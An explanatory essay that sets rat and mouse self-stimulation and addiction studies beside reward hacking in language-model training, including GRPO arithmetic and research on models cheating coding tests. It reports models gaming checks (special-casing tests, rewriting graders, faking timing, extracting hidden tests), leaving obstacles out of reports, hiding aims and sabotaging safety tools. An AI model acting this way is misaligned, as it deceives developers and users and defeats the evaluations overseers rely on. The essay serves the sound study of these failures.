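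The first rat given a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then reported on rats with electrodes in many parts of the brain. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of school revision notes, gives the results for all fifteen rats. The experimenters divided each session into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed the lever at least once. The four rats with septal electrodes did so in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals while the lever delivered current, and in 6 to 21 per cent after it stopped. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never pressed the lever while it delivered current, which suggests that they disliked the stimulation.

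This measure is coarse, since a rat that pressed once every 29 seconds would score 100 per cent. Olds and Milner still concluded that the reward's control over the septal rats was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that a rat in the test box stepped on the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour, and five times an hour or fewer after that. Rewarding current raised the rate to 200 or more an hour. With electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, rats often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and at one midbrain site they reached 7,000, nearly two presses a second. The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was. Of 76 electrodes that Olds's team placed as a rough random sample of the midbrain and forebrain, 36 led rats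 to stimulate themselves, 11 led them to avoid the current and 29 had no motivational effect.

Olds also tested how much pain the rats would tolerate. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation endured much more painful shocks than rats crossing for food after a day without eating.

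When rats had the lever continuously for a day or two, how much they pressed depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in its usual daily hour, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Olds took this as genuine satiation. The septal area had given Olds and Milner their most striking results in 1954, so the rats behind the famous image had electrodes in a region where stimulation can satiate.

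### Learning within one life

A rat can press a lever to trigger its own reward signal, and it learns from the result. When Olds's team turned off the current, the first lever-pressing rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One burst of current given without a press was enough to start it again. The learning also lasted from day to day in rats that ran a maze for stimulation. Their first run of the day averaged more than 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had not yet received any current on those later days, so they were relying on memory.

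The maze results also countered the criticism that the current merely forced a movement, as a seizure does. They show that the rats wanted the current, in Berridge and Robinson's sense, but not whether they liked it.

The signal also depended on the animal's bodily state. Hungry rats pressed more than full ones at some sites. Olds castrated one rat that had an electrode in its caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain. When its testosterone was low, it ignored currents of up to 55 microamperes, but after a testosterone injection it worked for 15 microamperes. Olds concluded that different parts of the reward system serve different drives, such as hunger and sex. An electrode therefore seems to activate circuits that the body already uses for other purposes.

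The same rat presses the lever, receives the current and undergoes the lasting change in its brain. This continues throughout its life, so it can unlearn the habit as well as learn it. The coding model's parameters are fixed in deployment, so it cannot unlearn its ten-line trick in the same way.

### Switching on dopamine neurons with light

An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, so Olds could not tell which of them mattered. Experimenters can now give a mouse's dopamine neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, place an optical fibre above them and let the mouse trigger the light. Only these neurons respond to the light directly, and no drug is involved.

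Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice readily learned to press a lever to stimulate these neurons. Unlike pressing for food, this pressing did not decline during the session. But when the number of presses needed for each burst changed, the mice adjusted their pace to match, which suggested to Rossi and colleagues that the mice were regulating how often they received stimulation rather than taking as much as possible. Rats space out their doses of cocaine in a similar way.

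*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes an experiment in which mice learned to poke their noses into a hole to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light. The neurons were in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to much of the brain's reward circuitry. Then, in an hour-long session on each of three days, every third burst of light came with a half-second foot shock. Some mice quickly cut back, while others kept stimulating themselves despite the shocks.

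The two groups had stopped at similar points in a separate test in which each further reward required more effort, so a simple difference in motivation probably does not explain the split. There may not be two distinct kinds of mouse, because the groups came from a clustering algorithm applied to behaviour in the last two punished sessions, and such algorithms can divide a continuous range into groups. Still, all of the mice could directly stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and some gave this up to avoid a brief shock, so access to the signal is not enough to produce compulsive use.

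Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their team in Geneva have studied how the animals that persevere differ from those that stop. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) let mice give themselves cocaine and then added a risk of foot shock. Again, only a fraction persevered. The team measured the ratio of AMPA to NMDA currents, which flow through two types of glutamate receptor, because a high ratio is a common sign that a synapse has grown stronger. In the mice that persevered, the ratio was high in both main types of output neuron in the dorsal striatum, a region that helps to select actions.

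Earlier studies had suggested that the crucial synapses carry signals from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to weigh up outcomes, to the dorsal striatum. According to Pascoli and colleagues, that work suggests that the strengthening of these synapses drives the shift from controlled to compulsive use, but does not establish when the synapses strengthen. The timing matters because strengthening that comes after the shocks might be a result of a mouse ignoring them rather than the cause. Glutamate carries the signal at these synapses, which fits the view that it matters more than dopamine in the later stages of addiction.

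### The minority that becomes compulsive

In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues adapted the diagnosis of addiction for rats. *Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior* lists their three criteria: the rat keeps seeking cocaine while a signal shows that none is available, will make an exceptional number of responses for a single dose, and keeps responding when the drug comes with punishment. Addiction-like behaviour appeared only after prolonged exposure.

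Across three later experiments, 20 of 124 rats, or about one in six, met all three criteria. The count was 5 of 45 in *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, 7 of 36 in *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior*, and 8 of 43 in a brain-imaging study, *[18F]-Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*. In each experiment, at least as many rats met none of the criteria as met all three.

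These shares depend on where the experimenters set the cutoffs. In the imaging study, a rat met a criterion if it scored above the 60th percentile of its own group. By that rule, no more than about 40 per cent of rats can meet all three criteria, however badly cocaine affects them, so the finding that addicted rats are a minority is partly a result of the method. The overlap between the criteria is more informative. If the three scores were unrelated, about 6 per cent of rats (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or roughly three in 43, would meet all three criteria. The study found eight, so the three behaviours tend to occur in the same animals.

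The amount of cocaine taken does not seem to explain the difference, though the evidence is mixed. In the imaging study, the rats that met every criterion had taken about as many doses over the whole of training as those that met none. In the study of 36 rats, however, the addicted-like animals were taking more by the last sessions.

Nobody has a reliable way to identify the vulnerable rats in advance. Two of these experiments tested possible predictors. One measured whether a rat is drawn to a cue for food or to the place where the food arrives, and the other measured how strongly a reward cue spurs a rat to work. According to the papers' titles, neither measure correlated with addiction-like behaviour. Redish's defence of his model, that it describes only the vulnerable few, therefore remains hard to test.

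These rats lived under the same conditions and still turned out differently. Copies of a trained language model share the same parameters, so if one copy is disposed to write the ten lines, they all are. A group of rats is more like a set of models from separate training runs.

### Cocaine or sweet water

Most of the experiments described so far gave the animal one reward to work for. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two. One lever delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices between them, ten minutes apart. Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred the saccharin.

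Lenoir and colleagues worked through the obvious explanations:

- The rats were not just thirsty, because they preferred cocaine to plain water.
- The dose was not too small. Raising it sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, did not change the preference.
- Speed did not explain the result either. Cocaine takes about six seconds to act, but the rats still preferred saccharin when it came 18 seconds late.
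- Nor did the rats lack experience of the drug. Eleven rats first had cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake more than tripled. When they got the choice, none of the eleven preferred cocaine.

The result is hard to explain with theories based on dopamine. When Lenoir and colleagues pooled the measurements from 18 papers, cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet drinks did, yet the rats preferred the sweet drink. They suggest that the brain's response to such high dopamine may be limited, that sweetness may work through a stronger pathway, perhaps one involving the brain's own opioids, or that cocaine also causes anxiety. The last explanation fits the experienced rats poorly, since they no longer hesitated before trying the cocaine lever.

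However, the test of experienced rats is weaker than it looks, because it may have included no vulnerable rats. If only one rat in six is vulnerable, a random group of eleven will contain none about one time in seven. The experiment shows that taking more and more cocaine does not make an ordinary rat prefer it to saccharin, but it provides less evidence about the rats that would meet all three criteria.

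In a follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, the experimenters measured how strongly rats prefer sweet water to cocaine. They kept cocaine at two presses and increased the number required for sweet water, to as many as 16 times that, until the rats switched. How much more a rat values sweet water is measured by the ratio of presses at which it chooses the two equally often. The follow-up concludes that most rats value cocaine less than sweet water.

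### Cocaine or company

Rats can also prefer the company of other rats to drugs. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 study by Marco Venniro and colleagues in which rats that had been taking cocaine could press a lever to spend time with another rat instead. Every rat chose company every time, unless the experimenters delayed it considerably or paired it with punishment. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, a review, reports that rewarding social contact protects against cocaine and heroin, even in rats that have taken the drug for a long time.

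The exceptions are important because delay and punishment are common in human company. A cocaine user who has ignored his sister's calls may have to wait for her to forgive him, and she may scold him first. The effect of company also depends on who provides it. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of harmful social influences on drug use, cites work in which rats took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any.

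Social contact and drugs seem to act on some of the same reward circuitry. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats will work to stimulate the neurons that meeting a young rat activates. A rat that chooses a companion over cocaine is therefore still using its reward system, but by an ordinary route.

In the rat experiments, the alternative draws the animal away from the drug because it offers a reward of its own. The coding model has no separate reward to draw it away from adding the ten lines, because repairing the program takes longer and earns the same perfect score on the tests.

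### Does the animal press until it dies?

The image of the starving rat has some basis. In one of Olds's early tests, a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours could find mash at the end of either arm of a T-shaped platform. It received brain stimulation halfway along the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* cites later studies in which rats chose to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the hypothalamus, even when this led to starvation.

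That paper claims to refute the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. Its rats received continuous current in the same tract for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilized within one to three weeks and then rose. However, the experimenters controlled the current, so the rats never had to choose between pressing a lever for stimulation and eating. The experiment shows that the stimulation does not by itself destroy appetite or health, but it doesn't show what rats would do if they had a lever.

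In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave rats a choice between brain stimulation and sugar pellets. The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference. But rats working for stimulation engaged more with the task and picked the larger of two rewards more consistently. The electrode site, current strength and kind of food may all help explain why these rats behaved so differently from Olds's.

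Monkeys have been more likely than rats to choose cocaine over food. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even while losing a great deal of weight. The food was usually bland, and in the studies that used lightly sweetened pellets, the monkeys had to do ten times as much work for the food as for the cocaine. But in one study that offered the two on equal terms, every monkey chose the highest dose of cocaine over a sugar pellet. Primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats, or a single dry pellet may not be appealing enough. On this evidence, an animal is most likely to neglect food for a drug or electrical brain stimulation when the food is dull or hard to get, and even then the outcome varies with the species and the placement of the electrode.

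## Coding models that pass the tests without doing the task

A rat pressing a lever triggers its own reward signal, but a language model in an ordinary training run has no direct way to do this, because separate software runs the tests, calculates the scores and changes the model's parameters. That software's calculations determine how strongly training reinforces a cheat and when the reinforcement stops.

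### One training step

The training software gives the model eight attempts at repairing the program that miscalculates delivery dates. The attempts differ because the model's output is partly random, and the grader runs the ten tests on each. In this simplified example, an attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

The software then works out each attempt's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the average for the group:

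*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here *R*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all eight scores. The advantages feed into the policy-gradient formula, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

*g* = (1/*G*) × Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

*G* is the number of attempts, *x* is the problem and *y*ᵢ is the text of attempt *i*. π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y*ᵢ given problem *x*, and ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise this probability fastest. Training therefore makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

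This way of computing the advantage comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, say that current training on tasks that software can check relies heavily on GRPO. The full method also limits how far the model can move in one step and drift from a reference model, but neither limit changes how the advantage works.

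Suppose two of the eight attempts add the ten lines that return the expected dates, and the other six try to repair the program and fail. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed repair has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes cheating more probable and those honest attempts less probable.

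Bay and Yearick prove that for pass-or-fail scores the whole update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average passing attempt and the average failing one, so the standard deviation measures how much the model learns from the problem. In their simplest case, a single parameter sets the odds of passing. If the model can pass only by cheating and at first cheats in 25 per cent of attempts, one update with a step size of 1 raises that rate to about 34 per cent. Real training uses many more steps, each far smaller.

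The table shows what happens as cheating spreads through the group, if every attempt that does not cheat fails.

| Attempts that cheat, out of 8 | Advantage of a cheat | Advantage of a failure | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

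Training can strengthen a cheat only after the model has tried it. If the model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of eight contains a cheat only about 8 per cent of the time. But when one cheat passes and the other seven attempts fail, the cheat gets the largest advantage in the table. Hard problems are therefore the most dangerous, because honest attempts rarely pass and a cheat is often the only one that does. On an easier problem, two honest repairs might pass alongside two cheats, and all four would get an advantage of +1 because the grader can't distinguish them.

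Once the model cheats in all eight attempts, every score is 1, the mean is 1 and every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the software needs a safeguard against dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual kind, a small minimum value for the divisor. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. They estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be silent on a collection of 215,608 maths problems, mostly because some problems are too easy or too hard for the model.

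The training signal fades gradually. At a cheating rate of 95 per cent, about a third of groups still contain at least one failed repair, and each of those groups pushes the rate a little higher, with nothing to push it back down.

Even correcting the grader may not help immediately. Suppose the developer adds tests that catch the ten lines, but the model now cheats in every attempt. All eight attempts score 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 again. Learning restarts only when the model happens to write something different that passes the tests.

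### A signal that learning can cancel

In Redish's model, cocaine adds a surge, *D*, to the prediction error, so the error never falls below *D*, however well the learner predicts the drug. The group-normalised advantage has no such term. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a bonus that every attempt receives cancels out.

Suppose the grader added a bonus of 0.025, the size of the surge in the earlier example, to each attempt that cheated. When all eight attempts cheat, each scores 1.025, so the mean is also 1.025 and the advantages are still 0. To imitate cocaine, someone would have to add the bonus after the software had subtracted the mean. Cheating would then become slightly more likely even when every attempt in the group cheated. The imitation would still be imperfect, because a probability cannot go above 1, whereas the value in Redish's original equation can grow without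 limit.

This contrast is an inference from the two formulas, not an experimental finding, but it does not depend on the details of GRPO. Earlier methods trained a second network, a critic, to predict the score. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that GRPO drops the critic and compares each attempt with its group. If a model always cheated, a good critic would come to predict a score of 1. The cheat would then receive the predicted score, so the error would be zero, as it is for a rat that fully expects its juice.

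When the reward prediction error falls to zero, the behaviour stops changing but continues. A rat keeps pressing the lever for juice, and a model keeps cheating. If a test suite only passes or fails, the cheating becomes routine and stays that way. It does not become a craving that deepens with every success, as people who compare reward hacking to addiction sometimes imagine.

### Saccharin rather than cocaine

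In the rat experiments, saccharin is a better match for the ten lines of code than cocaine. Sweetness normally comes with sugar, so saccharin makes the taste system give a misleading reading of what the rat has drunk, and the rat's brain then responds to that reading normally. Similarly, the test suite gives a misleading result for the ten lines, and the training software handles that result correctly. Cocaine, in Redish's account, changes the teaching signal after the evaluation has taken place.

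The comparison with saccharin helps show where the fault lies, though Lenoir and colleagues did not use saccharin to make this point. A developer can improve the measurement by writing better tests, but that remedy does not work on Redish's learner.

Some cheats go further than the ten lines and alter the grader. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to solve a programming-contest problem, the model replaced the function that judges solutions with one that always reported success, which is reward tampering. But if a model did this during training, its false scores would go through the same subtraction as true ones, and learning would stop once the model tampered on every attempt. To reproduce the effect of cocaine, a model would have to tamper with the software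 that computes the advantages or changes the parameters.

The comparison with saccharin fails in one respect. A rat tastes the saccharin it drinks, but a model normally has no access to the score its attempt earned.

### Training in which scores keep climbing

Learning stops in the example because no attempt can score more than 1. Some graders have no maximum score, and for those the comparison with an ordinary, predictable reward is less certain to hold.

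The clearest case is a speed task in which METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer in memory and returned it. The program also disabled the step that let the grader measure its true running time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. If a developer trained a model on such a task and scored it by measured speed without a cap, fakes that looked faster would keep outscoring those that looked slower, so training would go on rewarding better fakes.

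Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If two attempts score 1,001 and six score 1,000, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as when the scores were 1 and 0. A tiny improvement late in training therefore counts as much as the difference between success and failure did at the start. Random differences in measured speed would also produce advantages, but these should average out because they have no consistent direction.

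Reward models, which are networks that score text, are another case, and their scores need not have a maximum. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to text about mischievous creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then included their output in the training data for newer models, so the habit grew from one model to the next.

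Developers can also keep the model learning by changing which problems it trains on. A method called DAPO discards groups of attempts that all get the same score and draws more problems until it has enough groups with mixed scores. Training then moves away from problems where the model always cheats and toward those where it passes only some of the time, whether by cheating or honestly. A cheat that works on many problems could keep spreading across them, even though the model eventually stops learning from each one.

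In each of these cases, the model keeps learning because its score rises or its training material changes. Redish's learner, by contrast, keeps learning from the same dose of cocaine, as if a model kept learning from the same success on the same problem. A model with an uncapped speed score is more like a rat whose saccharin gets sweeter each time it drinks.

### What the model perceives

In the training step above, the model reads the problem and writes an attempt. After the attempt ends, the training software uses the score to change the model's parameters. No record of the attempt carries over to the next one, so the score's only lasting effect is a slight change in what the model tends to write.

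There are partial exceptions. A coding agent, meaning a model that can run programs and edit files by itself, may run the tests and read the results before submitting its work. Che and Wu's models could see a balance or a score on a dashboard. In both cases the model receives the number as text, like the rest of its input, and the advantage comes from a separate calculation. A model may also work out from the files it can read how the grader will evaluate its work.

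Models receive no reward in ordinary deployment. When a customer asks for a repair, the model adds ten lines and the tests pass, but no software computes an advantage. METR notes that the models it evaluates also receive no reward for their scores, and it takes their cheating as evidence of what they learned earlier, in training. Unlike the lever-pressing of Olds's first rat, a habit learned in training does not fade when the rewards stop.

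### Evidence from training itself

Most published cheating rates come from finished models, so they don't show how the cheating developed. Rogero cites evidence from during training, in a technical report by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team tracked its coding model's benchmark score as training went on, with and without software that blocked known cheats. Rogero reads the result as evidence that successful cheating during training reinforces itself. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that stores code, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

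Rogero also reproduces passages that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI collected in 2025 from models' chains of thought during training. A chain of thought is the working notes a model writes before it answers. In one passage, the model plans to make a checking function always return true. In another, it decides to skip the real work when a test supplies empty input, and adds "Let's hack." A model that plans its cheats like this doesn't have to find them by chance, so it may move quickly through the early rows of the table.

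### METR's report of June 2025

METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its collections of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in AI research, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30 per cent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though it also mentions task difficulty and differences in the software around the model as possible reasons. These figures come from a version of o3 that OpenAI had not yet released, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

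The true rates may be higher. For RE-Bench, METR's staff read runs with suspiciously high scores. Scores on HCAST cannot go above 1, so a cheat there looks like any other success. METR instead used another language model to flag suspicious HCAST runs for staff to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs from an older model, the methods together found five cheats but agreed on only two. The definition of reward hacking was also hard to apply. On one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training.

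METR asked o3 ten times whether one plan to cheat followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task, speeding up a program, 20 times with each of several instructions and counted how often o3's first response set out a plan to cheat. It did so 16 times with the original wording, 16 times after "Please do not cheat", 14 times after "Please do not reward hack", and 19 times when METR asked for only the methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs each, differences of this size could easily be chance.

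### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

An evaluator who sees a passing score usually has to work out whether the model earned it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making it impossible to pass honestly. It takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The instructions tell the model to put the written description first, so a model that passes must have cheated.

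ImpossibleBench makes two versions of each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that demands a different answer for the same input. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single file.

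The models had four main ways of cheating:

- editing the tests, which the instructions forbade;
- changing what "equals" means, so that every comparison succeeds;
- counting how often a test has called the function, and giving a different answer each time;
- recognising a particular test and returning the answer it expects.

The last of these is the trick with the ten lines, which OpenAI's models used most of the time on the one-off SWE-bench tasks. It can't satisfy two tests that require different answers for the same input, which may be one reason GPT-5 cheated less on the conflicting version.

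In these experiments, unlike METR's, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent with the loosest wording to 1 per cent with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The strictest wording forbade cheating and also gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

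In another experiment that supports this explanation, Zhong and colleagues told the models they could end a task by asking for a human to step in. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Alternatives also work well with rats, most of which give up cocaine when they can have sweet water or company. But the sweet water rewarded the rats directly, whereas asking for help brought the models no reward during the experiment. The models probably asked for help because earlier training had made them inclined to follow such instructions.

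Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Letting the models try again after a failure raised their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised their average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

These percentages measure how often a finished model passes by cheating when it has no other way to pass. They leave out failed attempts to cheat. They also don't estimate how often a model cheats in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

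### How cheating distorts a measure of ability

In June 2026 METR tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not say with any confidence how capable it was. METR normally reports a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

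METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
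|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Counting cheats as failures probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes measures something closer to skill at beating the tests. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time.

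Cheating had made the score uninformative even for people who knew about the cheating and had looked for it. Developers use such scores to choose between models and decide when one is ready, so the harm extends beyond the customers with the wrong delivery dates.

METR also found it reassuring that Sol cheated fairly openly, which it took as a sign that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It would worry more about a later model that showed far less cheating, since that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

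### Rates in 2026

The newest figures for cheating vary widely between models. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Fakti.bg news report, gives 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rates were much higher for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent.

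Gray Swan uses a broader definition of cheating than Zhong and colleagues. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. That is careless and perhaps dishonest, but it differs from writing ten lines to satisfy ten tests, so Gray Swan's rates can't be compared directly with those from ImpossibleBench.

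Developers also publish some reward hacking rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Two summaries of Anthropic's cards from 2026 give results on coding problems with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the technology site allthings.how covers Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheating rate, no special instruction | Cheating rate, told not to cheat |
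|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without an instruction not to cheat, Opus 4.7 cheated about as often as Opus 4.6, but the instruction reduced its cheating much more. All the figures are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests few attempts, perhaps 40 per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

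The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, with Claude models as an exception, but that more capable models cheated less on a benchmark called SpecBench. He also cites Naman Jain of the coding company Cursor, who had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. According to the review, Opus had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful runs instead of working one out. Such a solution may well work and might satisfy a customer, but the benchmark's designers meant to measure whether the model could solve the problem itself.

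The low rates for the newest OpenAI models call for some caution. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get round controls or take other unauthorised actions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card for the next version. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model may still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

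Records of real work avoid that problem, though they are harder to judge. Rogero describes an August 2026 study in which the research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of people using coding agents for cases where the agents misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both, and judged the behaviour flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts.

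## Models that learn to cheat in training and then misbehave elsewhere

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also start to misbehave on tasks that have no tests, even though its training rewarded only passing scores. A cocaine user may also lie and steal, but does so mostly to get cocaine.

### Anthropic's experiment

Betley and colleagues described the general effect early in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether ordinary training with faulty graders could cause the same effect.

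Training cannot strengthen a trick that the model never tries, so the researchers first made sure the model knew some. In one version of the experiment, they trained it on invented documents that looked like ordinary web text and described ways to cheat. In the other, they put hints in the prompt. One trick was to end the program before any test had run, which the grader counted as a pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks, taken from Anthropic's real training.

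At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it began to behave worse on unrelated tests. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they asked it to help with safety research by building a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In another test, the model is a trading assistant that learns its own role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the opportunity to invent the evidence.

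Ordinary safety training uses human preferences to guide the model's answers in chat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training removed the misconduct from tests that looked like chat, but up to 70 per cent remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

### Learning from examples of cheating

The wider misconduct can appear even when training involves no reward. In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate written examples of an assistant gaming an evaluation. The tasks were harmless, and many had nothing to do with computers. This training, called supervised fine-tuning, makes a model more likely to produce text like the examples, without a grader scoring its attempts.

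The trained models cheated at tasks they had not seen, and some also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Training on similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect, so fine-tuning in general does not explain it.

The drug analogy does not easily explain how cheating in training leads to misconduct elsewhere. In Redish's model, a learner has to take cocaine to get the dopamine surge that changes it, but a language model can pick up the wider misconduct by copying someone else's cheating.

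### Replications and failures in 2026

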